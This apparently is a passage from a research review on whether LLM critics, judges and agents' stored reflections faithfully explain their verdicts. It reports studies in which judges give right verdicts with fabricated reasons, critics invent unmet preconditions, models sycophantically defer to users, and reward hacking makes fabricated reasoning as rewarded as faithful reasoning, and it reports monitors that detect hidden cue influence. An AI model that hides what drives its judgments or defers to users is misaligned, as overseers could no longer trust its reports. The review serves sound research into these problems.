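| Stored experience | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 62 | 48 |
| Trajectories emptied | 65 | 43 |
| Trajectories irrelevant | 63 | 47 |
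| Summaries corrupted | 64 | 44 |
| Summaries irrelevant | 65 | 45 |
| Summaries replaced with symbols | 64 | 45 |

Here even the trajectories made little difference. The model presumably knew enough, or could find enough, to answer without them.

### The same success rate can hide different behaviour

Zhao and colleagues define faithfulness by behaviour, but their main tests measure success. An agent could follow a corrupted lesson to the wrong room, find nothing, and still complete the task within its step limit, so a measure of success would not detect that the lesson had changed its actions. A lesson could also help on ten tasks and hurt on ten others, leaving the average unchanged.

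The failures that Zhao and colleagues sorted by cause suggest the second possibility is real. In one, a user asked how much of a refund to expect for an order cancelled in 2022. A stored lesson was not to open an order's details if the total was already visible. The agent cited this lesson, reported a visible total of $2,126.32, and failed. Without the lessons, it opened the details of a different order and answered $365.42, which counted as a success.

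The lesson seems to have changed what the agent did, although one pair of runs can't rule out chance. The grading is also doubtful, because another example in the same paper dates the $365.42 order to May 2023, so it can't be the order that the user cancelled in 2022. To learn whether a planner uses a critique, investigators should therefore compare its actions as well as the grades.

### Reflections about the wrong object

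*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) argues that false reflections can trap an agent, though they would do little harm if agents mostly ignored their stored lessons. The paper analyses old logs of a Reflexion agent that used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, in 134 ALFWorld environments. The agent wrote at least one reflection in 50 of them. In 16 of those 50, at least half of the reflections after the first were near-copies of earlier ones.

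None of the 121 reflections from these 16 environments named the object in the task. In one environment, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. The environment restated the correct task before every attempt.

Dixit and colleagues then reran the 16 tasks under several conditions, with up to ten attempts at each:

| Condition | Tasks solved |
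|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, no memory | 2 of 16 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, reflections that must quote the failed step | 2 of 16 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, failure messages extracted by a program | 3 of 16 |
| GPT-4o mini, ordinary reflections | 2 of 16 |

The two tasks that the agent solved without memory took one attempt each, while the original agent had needed seven and eight. This is the study's best evidence that false reflections did harm, but it comes from only two tasks.

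In the program-based condition, ordinary code searched the record and listed actions that had produced the reply "Nothing happens" or that the agent had repeated. The model then wrote its reflection from this list. The share of reflections naming the right object rose from 0% to 86%. However, the new prompt also restated the task next to the list of failures, which alone might explain the improvement. The agent with these reflections solved one more task than the agent with no memory, a difference that could easily be luck.

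GPT-4o mini named the right object in all 142 of its reflections but solved only two tasks. In one environment, it copied the numbered, planning style of its reflections into its actions, so the environment couldn't execute them. The format of the reflections changed the agent's behaviour there, but naming the right object didn't help it solve the task.

The study's baseline also has a problem. Dixit and colleagues report that the original agent solved none of the 16 tasks within ten attempts, but the same table lists how many attempts each task originally took, and 12 of the 16 figures are below ten. If those figures are right, the original agent, with its false reflections, did much better than any of the reruns. It may have followed the restated task in spite of its reflections, or the analysis may have matched some reflections with the wrong tasks. Either way, the figure of 0 out of 121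 doesn't establish that the agent acted on what it had written.

The harm on two tasks where the agent got stuck is compatible with the small average effects that Zhao and colleagues found. Their summaries gave general lessons, and their averages covered whole benchmarks. A reflection about the specific task the agent is attempting could matter more, especially on tasks that researchers selected because the agent got stuck.

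### Critics that invented obstacles

An early study checked a critic's verdict and its explanation separately against the facts. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, tested GPT-4 on planning problems in which an agent must rearrange stacks of blocks. Every action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before the agent can perform it. For example, the agent can pick up a block only if its hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block.

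GPT-4 had to judge whether plans were valid and, if an action was impossible, name the first such action and its unmet preconditions. An ordinary program supplied the correct answers:

| Plans (100 of each kind) | Right verdict | Right explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Contain an impossible action | 70 | 8 |
| Can run, but miss the goal | 98 | 12 |
| Random | 100 | 2 |

The critic often invented unmet preconditions or missed real ones. On graph-colouring puzzles, where connected points must have different colours, it cited connections that didn't exist. A planner would have received much better information from the critic's verdicts alone than from its explanations.

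Even so, letting GPT-4 revise its block plans after reading its own critiques raised its success from 40% to 55%. In the separate test of explanations, GPT-4 also judged 40 of its own plans that contained impossible actions, and it correctly explained none of them. The improvement could have come from the verdicts and the extra attempts, so it isn't evidence that the explanations were true.

Stechly and colleagues also replaced the critic with a program whose verdicts were always right, and varied how much it told the planner. The planner could make up to 15 attempts, and the figures are the percentages of 100 problems solved:

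| Problems | One attempt | Told only "wrong" | Told the first error | Same prompt repeated 15 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocks | 40 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Blocks with disguised names | 4 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

In the last column, the planner received no feedback, and the program accepted the first correct answer. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from having many guesses and a reliable check. That fits three of the four rows, but not the ordinary block problems. There, naming the first error raised success by 47 points over a single attempt, while telling the planner only that its plan was wrong raised it by 20.

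These results come from GPT-4, which is now a very old model. Even at the time, having it reason step by step before its verdict raised its accuracy at checking Game of 24 answers from 87% to 99%, and the loop in which it critiqued itself went from solving 3% of the problems to solving 32%. Current models make far fewer mistakes of this kind, so the study is better evidence that verdicts and explanations can fail to match than of how often this happens now.

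### A diagnosis based on the wrong evidence

Later work gives clearer evidence that the content of a critique can matter. *REFLEX* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that searches for good control programs by repeatedly revising them. After each program runs, a critic writes a diagnosis from an image that summarises the program's behaviour. Another model call then revises the program using the diagnosis, without access to the image.

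Wang tested the system on Acrobot, a standard problem in which a program has to swing up a two-part pendulum. Some critics received an image that didn't belong to the program under revision, or a blank one. The averages cover ten runs per condition:

| What the critic saw | Model calls needed to reach the target |
|---|---|
| The correct image | 5.5 |
| A blank image | 9.5 |
| No critic in the system | 10.3 |
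| An image from another program | 14.7 |

A critic given the wrong image still produced a diagnosis, but the search took longer than with no critic. So the extra text or model call alone doesn't explain why the diagnoses helped. All ten runs in every condition reached the target, so an experiment that recorded only final success would have found no difference.

REFLEX also uses the diagnosis as a search query to find stored code for the planner, so a wrong diagnosis could do harm by retrieving unsuitable code, even if the planner ignored the diagnosis itself. In Wang's main experiments, the same system took a median of 12 or 13 calls on this problem, so the order of the conditions is more informative than the exact counts.

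Wang did not check whether individual diagnoses were correct. Like the critic's guess about missing tests in SWE-Search, a diagnosis from the correct image might have been wrong about the fault and still prompted a useful change.

### Testing one decision at a time

An investigator could avoid many of these difficulties by stopping a search at one node and rerunning only the planner. Suppose the rent plan names the right bank but transfers ten times the rent. The investigator gives the planner different critiques, asks for 50 proposals with each, and counts what the proposals change (all the numbers are invented):

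| Critique in the planner's input | Changes the bank | Changes the amount |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| A critique of an unrelated plan | 3 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| "The amount is ten times the rent" | 2 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| "The plan names the wrong bank" | 45 of 50 | 9 of 50 |

This planner almost ignores a critique that describes the plan correctly but follows one that misdescribes it. If a developer read the false critique in a log and then saw the plan switch banks, the critique would explain the switch. But the developer would be wrong to infer that the original plan had named the wrong bank, or that the critic had scored it low for that reason.

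## Does training a critic to give better reasons make them faithful?

A developer can try to train a critic to write better justifications, but the usual training for a judge won't do this because it rewards only the verdict. The judge compares two answers, writes its reasons and names the better answer. It earns 1 if a human expert chose the same answer and 0 otherwise.

The same issue arises when a model is trained to solve problems. *AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model must work out how many rhombuses 0.4 units wide make up a door 8 units wide. One solution divides 8 by 0.4 and gets 20. Another also gets 20, halves it to 10, adds 1 to make 11, and then gives 20 as the final answer. Both earn the full reward. Likewise, two critics can be equally accurate but give very different reasons.

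### Matching the reasons people give

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how often judges give the reasons that human experts give. They took comparisons that experts had explained in writing and had GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points, leaving out generic remarks. The judge then listed its own reasons, and another language model matched them to the expert's points. Each reason could match only one point, so a vague reason couldn't earn credit for several. Their measure, rationale consistency, is the average share of the expert's points that the judge matched.

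In one comparison, a user wanted advertisements for something called Tips, with a limit of 100, which the expert took to mean characters. The expert preferred answer B and made four points: A left out the name, used hashtags and broke the limit, while B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B, but o3 matched three of the expert's points and o3-mini matched none. o3-mini praised B's emoji, clear labels and heading "Under 100 Characters", but didn't count the characters.

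The best of 19 models matched only about 40% of the experts' points. o3-mini's figure was almost 50% lower than o3's, although their verdicts were about equally accurate. Wang and colleagues call a right verdict with wrong stated reasons "deceptive alignment", though the term usually refers to a model that hides its aims.

They then trained judges on a reward that combines the two:

reward = (score for the reasons) × (1 if the verdict is right, 0 if it is wrong)

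The judge's reasons score higher when the ones that match the expert's points come early in the list. If the expert made four points and the judge's first and third reasons match, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 ≈ 0.42. If the second and third match instead, the score is (1/2 + 2/3) / 4 ≈ 0.29.

A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way got 87.1% of verdicts right on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, two collections of comparisons with known answers. The same model trained on verdicts alone got 84.9% and 75.7%. The two training methods differed more in their effect on the reasons. Training on verdicts alone lowered rationale consistency from 25% to 21%, while the combined reward raised it to 37%. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% with verdicts alone and fell almost to zero with the combined reward.

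The improvement in the reasons carried over poorly to a new subject. On creative-writing comparisons with different annotators, training with the combined reward raised rationale consistency only from 24% to 25%, though training on verdicts alone lowered it to 17%.

### Checking the reasons against the answers

Experts' reasons are expensive to collect, and a reason can be good even if the expert didn't think of it. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, therefore check a judge's reasons against the answers it is comparing. Their method, DeCert, gives each justification three scores from 0 to 1:

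- **Soundness** is high if the claims are true of the answers and the conclusions follow from them. A conclusion that rests on a false claim scores no higher than that claim.
- **Coverage** is the share of the important issues that the justification addresses, weighted by importance. A language model lists up to six issues without seeing the judge's reasons or verdict.
- **Decision support** is high if the verified claims are enough to settle the verdict.

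DeCert's soundness is narrower than the standard set out earlier, which also requires the reasons to be sufficient. That part falls under decision support.

To calculate decision support, DeCert gives each criterion, such as correctness or clarity, a weight, and the weights add up to 1. On each criterion the comparison can lie anywhere from 1 (the chosen answer is better) to −1 (it is worse), unless a verified claim narrows the range. DeCert assumes the worst value that the verified claims allow:

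margin = sum of (weight × worst allowed value)

decision support = (1 + margin) / 2

Suppose a critic scores plan A 0.9 and plan B 0.6. Both pay the rent to the right bank, but A transfers ten times the amount due. A also has a comment on each step, and the critic writes "plan A explains each step". The claim is true, so soundness is 1. In DeCert's weights for general tasks, clarity counts for 0.15 and everything else for 0.85. The claim settles only clarity, so the margin is 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.70 and decision support is 0.15. If the wrong amount has importance 3 and the comments have importance 1, coverage is 1/(3 + 1) = 0.25.

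DeCert combines the three scores with a geometric mean, which here gives (1 × 0.25 × 0.15)^(1/3) ≈ 0.33. An ordinary average would give 0.47. The geometric mean makes it harder for a true claim to compensate for missing support.

To build training data, Sun and colleagues collected eight judgments of each comparison, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. If some verdicts were right and others wrong, they paired the best judgment with the worst, always ranking judgments with right verdicts above those with wrong ones. If all eight verdicts were right, they paired the best justification with the worst, as long as their quality scores differed by more than 0.25. About 3,000 of the 8,000 pairs came from these all-correct cases, which provide no signal for training on verdicts alone.

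In one such pair, the question was how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 trillion metres. Answer A was 6.62 hours, which is right, and answer B was about five minutes because of a conversion error. Both judgments favoured A. One identified the error and scored 0.98 for quality. The other called "about 5 minutes" factually correct, preferred A mainly for its presentation, and scored 0.49.

Sun and colleagues trained two small models to prefer the better judgment in each pair, after first fine-tuning them on the best judgments. These are the results on new comparisons from the same source as the training data:

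| | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After | Qwen3-8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 63.9% | 73.0% | 65.2% | 71.5% |
| Same verdict when the answers are swapped | 61.2% | 74.2% | 67.9% | 81.4% |
| Right in both orders | 45.2% | 60.0% | 53.6% | 62.9% |

The largest gain, 14.8 points for Llama in the last row, is relative to a judge with none of this training, and the initial fine-tuning accounts for 8.9 of those points. Adding the all-correct pairs to training on verdicts gives a better estimate of what the reasons contributed. It raised the share of verdicts that were right in both orders by 6.2 points on RM-Bench and 3.5 on JudgeBench, though some of that may come from having more training pairs.

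### How well judges check reasoning

DeCert relies on language models to check the claims and list the issues. In a test of 500 comparisons, GPT-4o mini, which lists the issues, found only 29% of those that people had identified. A justification could therefore get a perfect coverage score and still miss most of what people noticed.

Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, tested how well three models judge step-by-step reasoning. They took 450 mathematical solutions in which human annotators had approved every step, and had a language model rewrite one step so that it looked plausible but didn't follow. The judges either assessed that step on its own, given the steps before it, or had to find it in the full solution:

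| Judge | Caught the broken step | Wrongly flagged the original step | Located the broken step in the full solution | Wrongly flagged an intact solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

The judges were good at noticing a flawed step when they knew where to look. But when given a full solution, they often reported errors that weren't there. o4-mini also missed more errors in steps written mostly in words than in steps full of symbols, which is a concern for critics because their justifications are mostly words.

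The judges had more trouble noticing missing steps. When Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps from the middle of each solution, the judges gave average completeness scores of 2.9 to 3.3 out of 4. GPT-4.1 gave 2.2 when it could see what was missing. The judges date from 2025, and stronger ones may do better. But a developer who used judges like these to reward justifications would partly reward reasons that only look complete.

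"Faithfulness" in the benchmark's name means that the steps follow logically and none are missing. A judge with a perfect score on it would be good at checking whether reasoning is sound, but its verdicts would not show how the model reached its answer.

### From better reasons to faithful ones

After training, the critic that was swayed by the comment "carefully verified" might write that the plan names the right bank, amount and date. These reasons could all be true, match an expert's and justify the score of 0.9, even if the comment was still what raised it.

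Agreement with experts roughly measures plausibility, and DeCert's checks measure soundness. Both use only the text and the answers, so neither can show what produced the verdict. This is especially clear for the Llama judge. GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B wrote all the judgments it learned from, so those examples contained no information about what influenced Llama's own verdicts. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their analyses don't establish that the reasons reflect how the judge actually decides.

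This kind of training could discourage faithful reports. o3-mini got no credit for citing the heading "Under 100 Characters", but if the heading did sway its verdict, it accurately disclosed a misleading cue. The critic that wrote "plan A explains each step" may also have accurately explained its score. Such a critic can earn the same higher reward whether it stops relying on comments or only stops mentioning them.

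The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that if whatever assigns the reward has no access to a model's internal computations, faithful and fabricated reasoning can earn the same reward, and training will favour whichever is easier to produce or more reliable. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) raises this concern specifically about explanations, and proposes giving the reward model an estimate of which inputs caused the answer.

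Some experimental evidence suggests that optimising a critic's reasons for approval can make them a worse guide to its verdict. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge only for its reasons, it learned to give verdicts that were inconsistent with them. They tried to prevent this by multiplying the reward for the reasons by the reward for the verdict, but the combined reward can't detect when the reasons and the verdict are both right yet have little to do with each other.

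Still, there is a good argument that better reasons leave less room for hidden influences. In both methods, the judge writes its reasons before its verdict. If the verdict must follow from checked claims, a misleading comment can affect it only by changing those claims, and false or one-sided claims lose reward. The evidence-first protocol tries to force the verdict to follow from checked claims, while DeCert only encourages this through training.

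The results with swapped answers are indirect evidence for this argument. The order of two answers is never a good reason to prefer one, so a judge that changes its verdict when they are swapped is probably responding to something that isn't in its reasons. DeCert reduced these changes from 39% to 26% of comparisons for Llama and from 32% to 19% for Qwen, although the training never targeted order. When Sun and colleagues edited answers so that an important issue changed, Llama's reasons reflected the edit 88.9% of the time after training, up from 64.5%.

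It isn't strong evidence, though. A judge that is better at telling good answers from bad ones will be less affected by their order, even if its reasons play no part in its verdicts. The edited answers show that the reasons respond to the evidence, but not that the verdict depends on the reasons. Swapping can detect only the influence of order. The comment "carefully verified" moves with its plan, so a critic that always preferred the plan with the comment would give the same verdict in both orders.

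A more direct test would measure a planted cue's effect on the score before and after training, but neither study did this. If the planted comment raised the score by 0.5 before training and by 0.1 afterwards, the training would have reduced a hidden influence.

### Rewarding accurate reports

Other researchers reward explanations for being accurate about the model, whether or not the reasons are good. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model whose stated policy is to refuse a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". The policy is bad, but if the description is accurate, a user knows exactly when the model will refuse. A critic that accurately wrote "I give higher scores to plans with reassuring comments" would be useful in the same way.

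In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) turned the planted-cue test into a reward. They inserted a word into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. For example, if a question asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, adding "secretly" could change the answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit". They rewarded the model when its explanation mentioned an inserted word that had changed the answer, or left out one that hadn't. The model wrote its explanation after its answer, as SPIRAL's critic does.

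Before training, whether an explanation mentioned an inserted word had almost no correlation with whether that word had changed the answer. After training, the correlation was 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. Half of the inserted words had changed the answer, so a correlation of 0.54 means the explanations were right about 77% of the time, assuming they omitted words that mattered as often as they mentioned words that didn't. With planted opinions, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", the reported correlations are 0.66 and 0.61. But the paper gives the same two figures for a different experiment, in which the models only predicted whether the opinion had mattered, so one pair may be a reporting error.

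The models trained only to make that prediction learned to do it but still didn't mention the influence in their explanations, so disclosure apparently needs its own training. Disclosure also carried over poorly from one kind of cue to another. After training on inserted words, Llama's correlation on planted opinions was only 0.18, and Qwen showed no transfer. Cheah and colleagues used only the original model to determine which cues mattered. Training may have changed the models' answers, so some of the improvement could come from decisions that shifted to match the old labels. The explanations also became shorter, which avoids false mentions but can leave out useful context.

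In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained larger models that wrote their reasoning before the answer. They rewarded reasoning that let a second model predict how the first would answer if the question changed. When the reasoning failed this test, the model rewrote it to state what had influenced the answer, and the rewrite became a training example.

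Before this training, a monitor reading gpt-oss-120b's reasoning on logic problems with planted cues detected 12% of the cases where a cue changed the answer. After the model was trained, the monitor detected 87%, with false alarms below 3%. In one example, a user asked whether eating a husband's doughnut was morally unacceptable and said they thought the answer was no. The trained model reasoned that it was unacceptable, wrote that it would adjust its answer to match the user's view, and answered no. The model still deferred to the user but now said so in its reasoning, so a developer who wanted it to stop deferring would have to train for that separately.

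The gains were much smaller outside this setting. When the changed question was a related one with no planted cue, predictions improved by only about two percentage points, and on two of the four datasets the improvement came from changes in the answers, not better reasoning. Training also helped little with cues against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect. The monitor's score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. A critic trained to disclose that a "recommended" label raised its score might therefore still not disclose that a "deprecated" label lowered it.

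Planted cues may also make the problem look easier than it is. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts and edited the prompts to find its causes. For example, Gemma 3 27B gave the output range of some random-number code as 2 to 9, when it was actually 2 to 11. This mistake appeared in 26 of 30 responses when the code's two inputs were called "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were called "a" and "b".

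They then trained models on the results in two ways. Models trained to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour got better at it, including with new kinds of prompts and with planted hints. Models trained to write open-ended explanations, which is closer to a critic's task, had mixed results. Their explanations helped weak readers predict their behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations' confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour were often wrong.

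Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether the improvement in yes-or-no predictions came from self-knowledge. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and about each other, and each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other model did. The models had apparently learned what kinds of edits matter without using access to their own computations. A developer could therefore train a separate model to predict what changes a critic's scores and leave the critic unchanged.

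None of these studies trained a planning critic, but the method would transfer easily. The developer would have the critic score each plan with and without a feature such as a comment, a tool label or a redundant step. The developer would then reward the critic for naming the feature in its justification if the feature changed the score by more than, say, 0.1, and for leaving it out otherwise. The developer should repeat the scoring as training changes the critic, and keep some kinds of feature out of training for testing. If the critic then disclosed the influence of comments but not of tool labels, which it had never trained on, it would have learned only to mention comments rather than to report whatever changed its scores.
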